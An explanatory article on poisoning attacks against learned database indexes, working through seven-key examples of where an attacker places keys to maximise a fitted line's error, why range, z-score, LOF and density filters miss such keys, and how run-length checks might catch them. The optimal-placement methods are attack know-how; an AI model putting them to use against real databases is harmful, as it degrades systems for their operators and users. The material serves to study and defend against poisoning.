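# Why poisoned keys are hard to tell from legitimate keys: the limits of outlier detection for poisoned training data

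## Keys, ranks and the line fitted to them

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds examples to a machine-learning model's training data to make the fitted model less accurate. A common defence is outlier detection, which discards points far from all the others before anyone fits the model. This defence suits poison that is far from the rest of the data. But in learned indexes, a family of models that look up records in a database, the most harmful additions are right beside legitimate data, so outlier detection misses them.

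Someone who builds a learned index from several sources of records must decide which keys to trust before fitting anything. A key is the value by which a user will later look up a record, and here it is always a whole number. *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia, 2020), the first study of poisoning in learned indexes, gives the examples of patients who contribute their own medical data and security services to which any user can submit signs of an attack. One of the data sets in the original work on learned indexes held the longitudes of about 200 million features from a map that users maintain, so a person who could add a coffee shop to the map could also add a key to the data set.

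### How a learned index finds a record

An index over sorted data finds the position of a given key. The traditional index is the B-tree, a tree of keys that a lookup descends level by level, comparing the given key with the stored ones. In *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017) proposed calculating the position instead. Their simplest example is a set of a million consecutive keys starting at 1,000,000. Key 1,000,009 is at position 10, and one multiplication and one addition give the position of any key, however many keys there are.

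Real keys have gaps, so the calculation becomes an estimate. A key's rank is its position when all the keys are sorted, counting from 1. The cumulative distribution function (CDF) gives, for any value, the share of keys at or below it. Multiplying that share by the number of keys gives the rank. *A Critical Analysis of Recursive Model Indexes* (Maltry and Dittrich, 2021) points out that papers on learned indexes often write "CDF" for the rank itself. A model that predicts rank from key therefore approximates the CDF, and the simplest such model is a straight line.

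Maltry and Dittrich divide a lookup into prediction and error correction. The index first uses the line to estimate the key's position. Then it searches the sorted array around that position, going left if the key there is too large and right if it is too small. A bad prediction slows the search but never produces the wrong record. If the builder has stored the largest error the line makes on any key, the search can stay within that distance of the estimate. Marcus, Kipf and colleagues (2020) call error correction the "last mile" search in *Benchmarking Learned Indexes*.

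A larger error slows a lookup by widening the stretch to search, but lookup time grows more slowly than the error. Binary search halves the stretch with every comparison, so doubling the error adds roughly one comparison. *The Anatomy of Piecewise-Linear Learned Indexes* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) analyses indexes in which an error tolerance of ε positions leaves at most 2ε + 1 places to search, and the search time grows with the logarithm of ε. Attack papers mostly report the growth in error, and a hundredfold rise in error does not make a database a hundred times slower.

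One line rarely fits millions of keys, so Kraska and colleagues proposed the recursive model index (RMI), which uses many. In its two-stage form, a single top model makes a rough estimate of a key's position. The index uses that estimate to choose one of many small models, each a line fitted to its own block of neighbouring keys. With B small models and n keys, it multiplies the estimate by B/n and rounds down to get the number of the model to use. For 10,000 keys and 100 small models, an estimate of 4,200 leads to model 42, which makes the final prediction. In the 2017 tests, an RMI with 10,000 second-stage models found a key in the map data in 98 nanoseconds and took up 0.15 megabytes, compared with 265 nanoseconds and 13.11 megabytes for a B-tree.

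Poisoning acts on the small lines because nothing in an RMI limits how wrong one of them can be. Marcus and colleagues note that any model in the bottom layer could have a large maximum error. Studies of attacks usually give every line a block of equal size, though the original design does not require that. With the PGM-index, a later type of learned index, the builder sets the largest permitted error in advance, and the construction starts a new line wherever the old one would exceed it. Bad keys then add lines and make the index larger instead of increasing the errors.

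Recent papers differ on whether learned indexes are used widely enough for any of this to matter in practice yet. In *A Pragmatic Approach to Learned Indexing in RocksDB*, Vashisth, Michaud and colleagues (2026) wrote in May that learned indexes "are not yet used in production systems", though their abstract mentions only limited adoption. By September, Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) reported in *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* that high-performance databases and search engines had begun to adopt the PGM-index. Adoption has probably begun but is still at an early stage.

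### Seven keys, fitted by hand

The standard way to fit the line is least squares. It picks the slope w and the intercept b that make the mean squared error (MSE) as small as possible, the MSE being the average of the squared gaps between true and predicted ranks. No search is necessary, because the answer has a closed form. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, give it as follows:

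- w = Cov(key, rank) / Var(key)
- b = mean rank − w × mean key
- MSE = Var(rank) − Cov(key, rank)² / Var(key)

Var is the variance, the average squared distance of numbers from their mean. Cov is the covariance, the average product of each key's difference from the mean key and its rank's difference from the mean rank. In the formula for the MSE, Var(rank) is the total spread of the ranks, and the subtracted term is the part of that spread that the line accounts for. The ranks of n distinct keys are 1 to n, so Var(rank) equals (n² − 1)/12 regardless of the keys' values. Only the subtracted term depends on those values, so an attacker who has decided how many keys to add can raise the error only by making that term smaller.

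Sato and colleagues use an example with seven keys: 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39. The mean key is 152/7, or about 21.71, and the mean rank is 4. The variance of the keys is 170.78, the variance of the ranks is (49 − 1)/12 = 4, and the covariance is 25.71. The fitted line therefore has slope w = 25.71/170.78 = 0.1506 and intercept b = 4 − 0.1506 × 21.71 = 0.730. It accounts for 3.872 of the ranks' variance of 4, which leaves an MSE of 0.128.

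| Key | Rank | Predicted rank | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.03 | −0.03 |
| 11 | 2 | 2.39 | −0.39 |
| 13 | 3 | 2.69 | +0.31 |
| 19 | 4 | 3.59 | +0.41 |
| 32 | 5 | 5.55 | −0.55 |
| 36 | 6 | 6.15 | −0.15 |
| 39 | 7 | 6.60 | +0.40 |

The residual in the last column is the true rank minus the predicted rank. The prediction, rounded to the nearest whole number, is right for every key except 32. A lookup of 32 starts at position 6 and finds 36, which is too large, so it moves one place to the left and finds 32.

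The theorem in Kornaropoulos and colleagues that states the closed form has a misprint, which swaps the two variances in the expression for the error. On these seven keys, the printed version would give 5.47. The expression they later use to derive their attack is correct.

### What the attacker can do

Research on poisoned keys uses a threat model (assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do) that is fairly generous to the attacker. The attacker knows every legitimate key and can therefore fit the same line as the builder. The attacker may add up to a fixed number of keys before the builder fits the model. Each added key must be an unused whole number strictly between the smallest and largest legitimate keys. For the seven keys above, there are 31 such numbers.

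Kornaropoulos and colleagues defend the strong assumption of full knowledge on the ground that much of the data in this field is public. They add that an attacker who knows only the general distribution can build a substitute set and plan the attack on that. Restricting poisoned keys to the interior of the legitimate range, by contrast, makes the attacker weaker. Sato and colleagues, in their work on the PGM-index, exclude keys beyond that range as a conservative assumption because they would be easy to spot and remove. A simple range check therefore cannot prevent the damage found under this rule.

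The threat model also excludes attacks made after the index is fitted, and a check on training data does not apply to them. In *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, Jue (2026) distinguishes poisoning before the index is built from attacks that keep inserting keys while it is in use. Jue found that the continuing attacks did far more damage to ALEX, a learned index that reorganises itself as keys arrive.

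The poisoning rate measures how many points the attacker may add, and papers define it in two ways. Here it is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of legitimate ones, so adding one poisoned key to seven legitimate keys gives a rate of 14%. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the poisoned share of the whole set, so a rate of 20% by the first definition is 16.7% by the second.

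The paper by Jagielski and colleagues was the first systematic study of poisoning in ordinary linear regression. There, the attacker chooses both the input x and the output y of each added point, usually within the range of the existing data, and the legitimate points don't move. The attack makes the model's predictions less accurate, and people may act on those predictions directly. In a medical case study, one of the paper's attacks changed the recommended dose of the blood thinner warfarin for 75% of patients, by an average of 93.49%.

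The attacker chooses only the key, x. The output is the key's rank, which depends on the other keys. Kornaropoulos and colleagues give an example with ten keys, where an attack designed for ordinary regression would pick the point with key 40 and rank 1. That point cannot exist, because 40 would be the largest key in the set and its rank would have to be 11.

In exchange for this lost freedom, the attacker can move other points, because a new key raises the rank of every larger key by one. Suppose the attacker adds 8 to the seven keys. It takes rank 2, and the old line predicted 1.93 for it, so the new point lies almost exactly on that line. In ordinary regression, adding the point (8, 2) would leave the other seven points in place, and the MSE of the refitted line would fall slightly, from 0.128 to 0.113. With keys, 11 moves from rank 2 to rank 3, and every larger key also moves up by one,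 so 39 ends at rank 8. The best line through the new ranks has an MSE of 0.217, about 70% more than before. The attacker's best choice, which would raise the MSE further, lies directly beside a legitimate key.

In ordinary regression, adding a point that lies on the fitted line does not change the line, but a poisoned key can lie on the line and still damage the fit because it moves other points. Evidence from ordinary regression therefore does not carry over to keys without further argument.

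### Noticing, naming and keeping the model accurate

The claim that a filter "catches poison" can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The weakest claim for a filter is that it detects that the set contains poison, without identifying which points are poisoned. If the builder expected seven keys and received eight, counting them is enough. Counting is not enough at a realistic scale, because a database can easily grow by a few per cent for legitimate reasons. In experiments by Sato and colleagues, adding 4% more keys raised the MSE by up to ten times, and they conclude that tracking the number of keys is unlikely to be a reliable test.

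Identifying the poisoned points is harder. A filter can miss some of them, and it can also produce false positives, which are legitimate points marked as poisoned. The builder needs to know the number of false positives as well as the share of poison caught, because a filter that marks every point catches all the poison.

Keeping the model accurate is a different aim, and the builder can sometimes achieve it without identifying any poisoned keys. Sato and colleagues can calculate an upper bound on the error that a given number of added keys could cause, so a builder who can tolerate, say, a tenfold rise in MSE can work out how many new keys to accept, whoever sent them. Other methods are designed for both aims. TRIM, the defence that Jagielski and colleagues designed for ordinary regression, repeatedly fits the model while leaving out the points with the largest residuals, and they present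 it as a way both to isolate most of the poison and to learn a sound model. Combining the aims makes sense in ordinary regression because any poison that survives the trimming lies close to the line and has little effect on it.

With keys, repairing the fit can conflict with keeping every record in the array. Suppose a filter correctly flags the added key 8, and the builder leaves it out of the fit but keeps its record. That record still occupies rank 2, so the seven legitimate keys stay at ranks 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The best line through them has an MSE of 0.213, barely better than the 0.217 with the poisoned key included. To get back to 0.128, the builder has to remove the record from the array. If the builder does this for every flagged key, each false positive removes a legitimate record that users can then no longer find there.

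## Where an attacker would put the keys

An attacker who may add one key to the seven in the example can choose among 31 unused numbers, and most of them do little harm. Averaged over all 31 choices, adding a key raises the MSE from 0.128 to 0.189. Eight of the numbers, 21 to 28, make the line fit better. The most harmful choice is 12, which raises the MSE to 0.298, or 2.3 times its original value. Kornaropoulos and colleagues noticed that the most harmful keys are always right beside legitimate ones, and Sato and colleagues later proved it.

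### Searching the gaps

An attacker could find the most harmful key by trying every unused number and refitting the line each time. If n legitimate keys lie in a range of m numbers, this takes about m × n steps, which is too many when the range contains billions of numbers. Kornaropoulos and colleagues shortened the search in two ways.

The attacker doesn't have to recompute the MSE from scratch for each candidate key. The closed form for the MSE uses only a few totals, such as the sum of the keys and the sum of each key times its rank. When the added key moves from one candidate to the next, updating these totals takes the same small amount of computation however many keys there are.

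The larger speedup came from the shape of the error. In every experiment they ran, the MSE across the gap between two neighbouring legitimate keys was convex, meaning that its plot curves upwards like a bowl. A convex curve is highest at one of its ends, so the attacker needs to check only the first and last unused number in each gap. With at most two candidates per gap, the whole search takes time proportional to n.

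For the seven keys, this leaves 11 candidates instead of 31:

| Gap | MSE at first unused number | Lowest MSE in the gap | MSE at last unused number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 11 | 0.193 (key 3) | 0.187 (key 5) | 0.267 (key 10) |
| 11 to 13 | 0.298 (key 12) | 0.298 (key 12) | 0.298 (key 12) |
| 13 to 19 | 0.267 (key 14) | 0.194 (key 18) | 0.194 (key 18) |
| 19 to 32 | 0.154 (key 20) | 0.068 (key 25) | 0.204 (key 31) |
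| 32 to 36 | 0.256 (key 33) | 0.256 (key 33) | 0.287 (key 35) |
| 36 to 39 | 0.298 (key 37) | 0.290 (key 38) | 0.290 (key 38) |

Key 12 does the most damage, at 0.2984, followed by key 37 at 0.2977. Key 8, the earlier example, gives 0.217. It lies inside the first gap, and an attacker could do more damage by moving it right until it is next to 11.

### What the shifted ranks do to the line

With 12 added, the full set is 2, 11, 12, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39. The refitted line has slope 0.1761 and intercept 0.891.

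| Key | Rank before | Rank after | Residual before | Residual after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.03 | −0.24 |
| 11 | 2 | 2 | −0.39 | −0.83 |
| 12 (poisoned) | none | 3 | none | −0.004 |
| 13 | 3 | 4 | +0.31 | +0.82 |
| 19 | 4 | 5 | +0.41 | +0.76 |
| 32 | 5 | 6 | −0.55 | −0.52 |
| 36 | 6 | 7 | −0.15 | −0.23 |
| 39 | 7 | 8 | +0.40 | +0.24 |

Key 11 keeps rank 2, but key 13 moves up to rank 4. The two keys differ by 2 in value and now also by 2 in rank, while the line rises by only 0.35 between them. The line is too shallow to fit both points, so it passes about 0.8 above the first and about 0.8 below the second. Keys 11, 13 and 19 together account for 81% of the squared error.

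The poisoned key itself adds almost nothing to the error. The line predicts rank 3.004 for it and its true rank is 3, so it fits better than any other key in the set. Nearly all the added error comes from the legitimate keys, five of which have moved up a rank. Kornaropoulos and colleagues call this the compound effect of an insertion.

### Why the most harmful key touches a legitimate one

Suppose the attacker slides the added key along a gap without passing a legitimate key. Every rank then stays the same, and only the value of one key changes. The rate at which the MSE changes as that key moves right is

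(2w / N) × (predicted rank − true rank),

where N is the number of keys including the poisoned one, w is the slope of the refitted line, and both ranks are those of the poisoned key. (Sato and colleagues print this formula with the slope inverted and the opposite sign. The version here follows from the definition of the MSE and agrees with the figures above.)

The line has a positive slope, so moving the poisoned key right increases the MSE if the line predicts too high a rank for it, and moving it left increases the MSE if the predicted rank is too low. In both cases, the attacker gains by moving the key further from the line until it is next to a legitimate key.

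That argument isn't yet a proof, because the line changes every time the key moves. The sign could switch back and forth within a gap and leave a peak in the middle. Sato and colleagues rule this out by differentiating a second time. They show that the expression that determines the sign increases steadily as the key moves right. Its rate of increase is a positive multiple of the covariance between all the other keys and their ranks. That covariance is positive because the keys and ranks are both in increasing order.

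As the poisoned key moves up through a gap between legitimate keys, the MSE rises all the way across, falls all the way across, or falls and then rises. It is therefore highest at one end of the gap, so the most harmful single key is always next to a legitimate one.

This result is slightly weaker than the convexity Kornaropoulos and colleagues had conjectured, because a curve can fall and then rise without being convex. Experiments have consistently supported convexity, but nobody has yet proved it. The attack works without it, since the weaker result guarantees that checking the ends of the gaps finds the best key.

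The formula also helps explain which gap the attacker should choose. A poisoned key at 10 has rank 2, and the line refitted with it predicts 2.72, so the error would grow if the key moved right. At 14, the key has rank 4 and the refitted line predicts 3.29, so the error would grow if the key moved left. The error peaks between them, at 12.

More generally, the error peaks where the points, from left to right, cross from below the line to above it. In the original fit this happens between 11 and 13 and between 36 and 39, and these gaps contain the two most harmful keys. Between 19 and 32 the points cross from above to below, and most keys added there improve the fit.

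Points can cross from below the line to above it only where the ranks rise faster than the line, which happens where keys are unusually close together. The original line rises by one rank for every 6.6 units of key, while keys 11 and 13 are 2 apart and keys 36 and 39 are 3 apart. The attacker gains most by adding keys to a stretch that is already dense, because this makes a steep part of the CDF steeper. Kornaropoulos and colleagues had described their attack similarly, as crowding dense areas to make the CDF less like a straight line.

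Sato and colleagues observed that harmful keys also gather at the two ends of the range. If the legitimate keys follow a strongly curved distribution, such as a normal or exponential one, the line's error tends to be largest at the ends, and a key placed there adds a large squared error. Such a key may fit the line worse than 12 does, but it fits about as badly as the legitimate key next to it, because the two differ by only one in value and one in rank.

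### Adding more than one key

Kornaropoulos and colleagues proposed a greedy attack for inserting several keys. It finds the most harmful single key, adds it to the set, and repeats the search on the enlarged set until it has added the permitted number of keys. Each round takes one pass over the keys. The researchers had no proof that this is the best possible attack, but it matched an exhaustive search on every data set they tried.

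Sato and colleagues found the seven-key counterexample, in which the greedy attack misses a better pair of keys. The attack adds 12 and then 10, which raises the MSE to 0.560. Adding 37 and 38 instead raises it to 0.602, about 7% higher. The greedy attack doesn't choose this pair because adding 12 in the first round gives an MSE 0.0007 higher than adding 37, and it never removes a key it has added. Adding 12 and 37, the two best single keys, gives an MSE of only 0.391, so here the attacker does much better by putting both keys close together.

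Sato and colleagues proved that in an optimal attack with several keys, every poisoned key is next to a legitimate key or connected to one by an unbroken chain of other poisoned keys. If an attacker adds 9 and 10, for example, 10 is next to the legitimate key 11 and connects 9 to it. The pair 25 and 26 can't be part of an optimal attack because they are alone in the middle of a gap.

The result for single keys doesn't rule out isolated blocks. In the pair 25 and 26, neither key can move inwards because the other is in the way, and moving one outwards might reduce the error. Sato and colleagues therefore slide the whole block at once. The covariance argument still works, with one extra positive term for the keys inside the block. Shifting an isolated block one place in one direction or the other always increases the error, so a set of keys that contains such a block isn't optimal.

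The theorem also lets us find the best attack exactly in small cases. For two poisoned keys in the example, it reduces 465 possible pairs to at most 91 arrangements. With 50 legitimate keys in a range of 1,000 and five poisoned keys, it reduces roughly six trillion combinations to fewer than 90 million, few enough for a computer to check.

A similar result holds if the builder cares about the largest error on any key instead of the average. In their later work on the PGM-index, Sato and colleagues proved that some optimal attack always consists of keys that touch legitimate ones directly or through a chain. This is weaker than the result for the MSE, because other optimal attacks may exist. For the keys 1, 15, 17, 21, 32, 37 and 39, adding 19 is among the best single choices although it touches no legitimate key. A defender who measures the largest error therefore can't assume that every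 optimal poisoned key has a legitimate neighbour. The greedy attack can fall short here too, because the best pair for the same seven keys is 33 and 34, neither of which is a best single choice.

### How close the greedy attack comes

Most published damage figures come from the greedy attack, so a defender needs to know how much more damage the best attack could do. Sato and colleagues could compute the highest possible MSE in 3,000 small cases with 50 legitimate keys, and the greedy attack always reached at least 93% of it.

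Exact search is infeasible for sets of 1,000 keys, so the greedy attack was compared with a proven upper bound on the MSE that any attack with the same number of keys can reach. The comparison used three real data sets and three synthetic ones. The greedy attack's MSE was within about 3% of the bound on average and never more than 20% below it. The median gap was under 1% in all three real data sets. The bound is somewhat higher than the true optimum, so the greedy attack is at least this close to the best possible attack.

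The gap was widest for uniform and normal keys, particularly at high poisoning rates. In separate tests with different numbers of keys, the greedy result fell to 64% of the ceiling in one case, though the averages stayed above 91%. A defender can treat a greedy result as a fair estimate of the worst case, with some margin added.

### The usual shape of the best attack

The exact solutions revealed a common pattern, which Sato and colleagues call Segment + Endpoint. The poisoned keys form at most three blocks: one starting at the smallest legitimate key, one ending at the largest, and one in between. The attacker fills every unused number within a block, which may also contain legitimate keys. The pair 37 and 38 is a single block at the upper end that fills the gap between 36 and 39.

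Attacks of this shape matched the true optimum in all 3,000 small cases. In tests with 1,000 keys, they never did worse than the greedy attack, and on uniform keys and one of the real data sets they sometimes reached an MSE about 16% higher. An attacker can find them without an enormous search. Sato and colleagues give a fast approximate method that always came within 0.01% of the best attack of this shape, though it took about 20 times as long as the greedy attack.

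There are exceptions, but they had to be constructed. In one, the legitimate keys are the whole numbers from 0 to 16 and from 48 to 64, except 1, 8, 56 and 63. The best pair of poisoned keys is 8 and 56, each of which fills a one-number gap in a different run of keys. They form two separate blocks in the interior, while the pattern allows only one. Each poisoned key still has a legitimate key on both sides.

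A defender can expect the strongest attacks to completely fill a few stretches of numbers rather than scatter keys across the range. A filter could look for filled stretches, but whether this would separate poisoned keys from legitimate ones depends on how often legitimate keys also form them, as consecutive customer numbers would.

### How much damage one line suffers

Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested the greedy attack on single lines fitted to uniformly distributed keys. They chose uniform keys because the keys within one small block of a learned index are often spread fairly evenly. They varied the number of keys, the poisoning rate (up to 15%) and the share of all numbers in the range that legitimate keys occupy, called the density (5%, 10%, 50% or 80%). They used 20 sets of keys for each setting.

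Poisoning raised the MSE by up to 100 times. Because the MSE is an average of squared errors, this corresponds to a typical error about 10 times larger. This is consistent with a second measurement, in which the average distance between predicted and true positions after poisoning was about 5% of the whole data set, roughly 10 times the distance before. In one setting the average was about 200 positions. The largest error on any key was about twice the average.

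The attack did much less damage at high density, because the attacker had fewer places to choose from. At a density of 80%, there is only one unused number for every four legitimate keys. An attacker with a poisoning rate of 15% fills 60% of the unused numbers, including many where a poisoned key does little harm. At a density of 5%, there are 19 unused numbers for each legitimate key, and the same poisoning rate fills less than 1% of them.

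The figure of 100 times is also partly due to the low MSE before the attack. A line fits uniform keys very well, so even a moderate error is large by comparison. When Kornaropoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment with normally distributed keys, which a line fits poorly, the increase was at most 8 times. Anyone comparing two attacks or two filters therefore needs the original MSE as well as the multiple.

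The same paper gives a smaller example, in which adding 10 poisoned keys to 90 uniformly distributed ones, a poisoning rate of 11%, increased the MSE 7.4 times. The poisoned keys clustered where the legitimate keys happened to be closest together, and the paper notes that it is hard to tell the two apart.

Lookups slowed down far less than the MSE rose. Sato and colleagues timed lookups on single lines fitted to sets of 1,000 keys and found that they took up to 1.6 times as long at a poisoning rate of 20%. Adding the same number of keys at random barely changed the time, so the slowdown came from where the attacker put the keys, not from the larger set. Damage to one line doesn't necessarily slow a complete index much. Jue found that greedy poisoning before the index was built slowed ALEX by at most 3%.

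### Why attacks on ordinary regression look different

An attacker who can choose the output as well as the input does best by moving poisoned points away from the line. Jagielski and colleagues derived how their attack should adjust each point, and every step moves the output further from the original line because a more distant point pulls the line harder. The most effective points end up near the corners of the permitted range, where both the input and the output are extreme.

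The seven keys show how much this matters to a filter. If we treat them as ordinary data, with the ranks 1 to 7 as fixed outputs, the attacker can add a point with input 39 and output 1. Both values are within the existing range. The refitted line tilts down towards the new point, and the MSE on the seven legitimate points rises from 0.128 to 1.04. The line predicts 5.02 for the poisoned point, so its residual is −4.02, twice the size of any other. Key 12, the most harmful addition when rank fixes the output, had a residual of −0.004.

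## Checking keys by range, distance and density

The simplest checks use only the key values, without a fitted line. They take little computation, so a builder would normally run them first. In the example, the best single-key attack adds the key 12, which makes the set 2, 11, 12, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39. A check works on this set if it ranks 12 as the most suspicious key.

### Range limits

A range check accepts a key x only if L ≤ x ≤ U, where L and U are fixed limits. The check is worth running because a key far outside the range can do much more damage than any key inside it. Inserting the key 1,000 alongside the seven legitimate keys raises the MSE from 0.128 to 3.31, about 11 times the MSE of 0.298 after inserting 12. The distant key makes the fitted line almost flat across the other seven.

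The limits have to come from somewhere other than the submitted keys. If the builder uses the smallest and largest keys received, an attacker who sends a key of 1,000 raises the upper limit to 1,000. Physical limits, such as −180 and 180 degrees for longitude, avoid this weakness, as do limits taken from trusted data (a sample known to contain no poison).

An attacker who stays inside the limits can still do a lot of harm. Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked an RMI built on 5,300 distinct salaries of Miami-Dade County employees. They had removed the outliers by keeping only salaries between $22,733 and $190,034. At poisoning rates of 5% to 20%, the attack raised the index's average MSE by 4 to 24 times, and the MSE of individual lines by up to 70 times.

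### Distance from the centre

The z-score measures how far a key lies from the mean, in standard deviations:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

A common rule flags any key whose z-score is above 3 or below −3. The eight keys have a mean of 20.5 and a standard deviation of 12.64, so the poisoned key 12 has a z-score of −0.67, while the legitimate keys 2 and 39 have −1.46 and +1.46. This rule can't flag anything in such a small set, because no z-score among N keys can exceed √(N − 1), which is 2.65 for eight keys. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold low enough to flag 12 also flags five legitimate keys.

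The interquartile range (IQR) is the distance between the first quartile Q1 and the third quartile Q3, which enclose the middle half of the data. The usual rule flags keys below Q1 − 1.5 × IQR or above Q3 + 1.5 × IQR. Using the medians of the lower and upper halves as quartiles, Q1 is 11.5, Q3 is 34 and the IQR is 22.5. The limits are then −22.25 and 67.75, so the rule flags no keys.

Both rules would fail on any other set too. Each accepts only keys within one interval. The poisoned keys lie between the smallest and largest legitimate keys, so an interval that excludes a poisoned key must also exclude at least one of those two legitimate keys.

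### Distance from neighbouring keys

A key near the centre of the data can still be unusual if it sits alone in a wide gap. To find such keys, a builder can measure d_k(x), the distance from key x to its k-th nearest neighbour, and flag the keys with the largest distances. With k = 1, the distance is 9 for key 2 and 6 for key 19. For key 12 it is 1, the smallest possible distance between distinct whole numbers.

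Every poisoned key in an optimal attack on the MSE is adjacent to another key, so its nearest-neighbour distance is always one, the lowest possible score. No threshold on that distance can flag it without flagging every other key. Raising k doesn't separate a poisoned key from the legitimate key beside it either, because the k-th nearest-neighbour distances of two keys that are one apart differ by at most one.

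A fixed distance threshold also ignores context, since a gap of 6 may be normal in one part of the range and strange in another. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues designed the local outlier factor to correct this in *LOF: Identifying Density-Based Local Outliers* (2000). It compares the crowding around each point with the crowding around that point's neighbours, in three steps:

- The reachability distance from p to a neighbour o is the larger of d_k(o) and |p − o|.
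- The local reachability density of p is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from p to its k nearest neighbours.
- LOF(p) is the average local reachability density of those neighbours, divided by that of p.

An LOF score near 1 means a point is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a score well above 1 means it is more isolated than they are. With k = 2, the neighbours of key 2 are 11 and 12, at reachability distances of 9 and 10, so key 2 has a local density of 1/9.5, or 0.105. Its neighbours have an average local density of 0.583, so its LOF is 0.583/0.105 = 5.54.

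### Estimated density

A kernel density estimate replaces each key with a small bump and adds up the bumps. Rosenblatt introduced the method in *Remarks on Some Nonparametric Estimates of a Density Function* (1956), and Parzen developed it in *On Estimation of a Probability Density Function and Mode* (1962). For N keys x₁ to x_N, the estimate at x is

f(x) = (1 / (N × h)) × Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h),

where K is the shape of the bump, usually the normal curve, and the bandwidth h sets its width. An outlier filter flags the keys where f is lowest.

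| Key | z-score | Distance to nearest key | LOF (k = 2) | Estimated density (h = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.46 | 9 | 5.54 | 0.0142 |
| 11 | −0.75 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.0337 |
| 12 (poisoned) | −0.67 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.0346 |
| 13 | −0.59 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.0347 |
| 19 | −0.12 | 6 | 3.79 | 0.0217 |
| 32 | +0.91 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.0213 |
| 36 | +1.23 | 3 | 1.27 | 0.0256 |
| 39 | +1.46 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.0221 |

Key 2 is the most suspicious key by every measure, though key 39 ties with it on the z-score. Key 12 has the third-highest LOF, but only because the set is so small that the reachability distance from key 12 to each neighbour is 2 instead of the true distance of 1. With k = 3, its LOF falls to 1.02, and five legitimate keys score higher.

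Removing keys based on these scores makes the index worse. If the builder removes key 2, the MSE of the refitted line rises from 0.298 to 0.327. If the builder also removes key 19, which is second on the LOF list, the MSE rises to 0.352. Both removed keys are legitimate, and the poisoned key is still in the data.

All these filters rely on poisoned keys being far from other keys, but the attacker inserts them where keys are already dense. A filter that looks for isolated keys therefore rates the poisoned keys as some of the most normal in the set.

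### Looking for crowding instead

A builder could reverse the test and flag the places where keys are too crowded. With a bandwidth of 5, the estimated density of the eight keys is highest at 13, with 12 a close second. With a bandwidth of 2, it is highest at 12. Either way, the filter points to the run 11, 12, 13, but the builder cannot tell from the values which of the three the attacker added. The run is also not unusual, since eight keys placed at random among 38 numbers would contain about 0.24 runs of three on average.

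The reversed test is much stronger on larger, sparser sets. If n keys fall at random among m whole numbers, the expected number of places where L consecutive numbers are all keys is about

m × (n / m)^L.

Many of the experiments by Sato and colleagues use synthetic sets of 1,000 keys among 100,000 numbers. In a set of this size, chance produces on average about 10 pairs of consecutive keys, 0.1 runs of three and 0.00001 runs of five. The strongest known attacks pack their keys into at most three solid blocks. An attacker who adds 100 keys this way creates at least one run of 34 or more, which would practically never occur by chance.

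The test doesn't depend on the three-block pattern, which has exceptions. Optimal and greedy attacks on the MSE both place poisoned keys in runs extending outwards from legitimate keys, so each poisoned key adds at least one consecutive pair. Forty poisoned keys, a rate of 4%, would raise the number of pairs from about 10 to about 50 or more, while random variation is typically only about three pairs.

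The attack on the PGM-index would be even easier to see. Sato and colleagues spread 200 million synthetic keys over a range of about 9 × 10¹⁸ numbers, where chance would produce about 0.004 consecutive pairs in the whole set. Even one consecutive pair in data like this would be suspicious, and with the error tolerance set to 128 positions, their attack adds blocks of 28 to 257 consecutive keys.

These figures come from a calculation that assumes random placement, and no published study appears to have tested a run-length or excess-density filter on poisoned keys. Kornaropoulos and colleagues discuss detection but report no test of a filter. Jue lists structural monitoring among the defences left unevaluated. Sato and colleagues suggest that the block pattern might help defenders design detection triggers, though they also describe poisoned keys as hard to detect. That description fits filters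 that look for outliers but is probably too pessimistic for sparse, evenly spread keys.

The test weakens as legitimate keys fill more of the range. For 1,000 keys placed at random, it changes as follows:

| Share of numbers that are keys | Unused numbers per key | Expected consecutive pairs | Run length expected at most 0.01 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 10 | 4 |
| 5% | 19 | 50 | 5 |
| 10% | 9 | 100 | 6 |
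| 50% | 1 | 500 | 18 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 800 | about 50 |

At 80% density, a run of 34 keys is not unusual, but the attacker has few places left to add keys and so does less damage. If customer numbers run from 1 to 1,000 without a break, the attacker can't add any key inside that range. If a few numbers are missing and the attacker fills them all, the ranks form a straight line and the MSE falls to zero.

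Poisoned keys are harder to detect when identifiers are issued in several long runs with wide gaps between them, for example if a company numbers the customers of each branch from a different starting point. Long runs are then normal, and the gaps leave plenty of room for poisoned keys. If an attacker extends one run by 100 numbers, a run-length check would not flag the change.

On data of that kind, the ordinary distance check can be useful. Sato and colleagues construct a set of long consecutive runs separated by wide gaps and add one poisoned key in the middle of each gap. Each added key forces the PGM-index to use one more line, which in standard settings is the most that any added key can do. A nearest-neighbour check would find all of them. A builder therefore needs to check for both isolated and crowded keys, because the most harmful positions depend on the data and the type of index.

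### What an attacker gives up by spreading keys out

An attacker who expects a run-length check can leave gaps between the keys. Suppose the attacker can't add a key right next to any of the seven legitimate keys. The best choice is then 34, midway between 32 and 36, which raises the MSE to 0.269. This is only 10% below the 0.298 from key 12, and the resulting set has no consecutive keys.

Spreading poisoned keys over the whole range weakens the attack far more. Sato and colleagues compared their packed attacks on the PGM-index with two scattered ones, which chose keys at random from either all unused numbers or only those beside legitimate keys. At a poisoning rate of 10%, neither scattered attack increased the number of lines by more than a factor of 1.3 on eight of the nine data sets, or 2.42 on the ninth, the YCSB benchmark. The packed attacks increased it by factors of 1.46 to 24.5 on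 the eight and 120 on YCSB.

The scattered keys did little harm even though they were next to legitimate ones, so adjacency alone does not make a poisoned key effective. Evenly scattered keys raise the ranks steadily from one end of the range to the other, and a slightly steeper line can fit the new ranks. Most of the damage comes from concentrating many keys in one part of the range.

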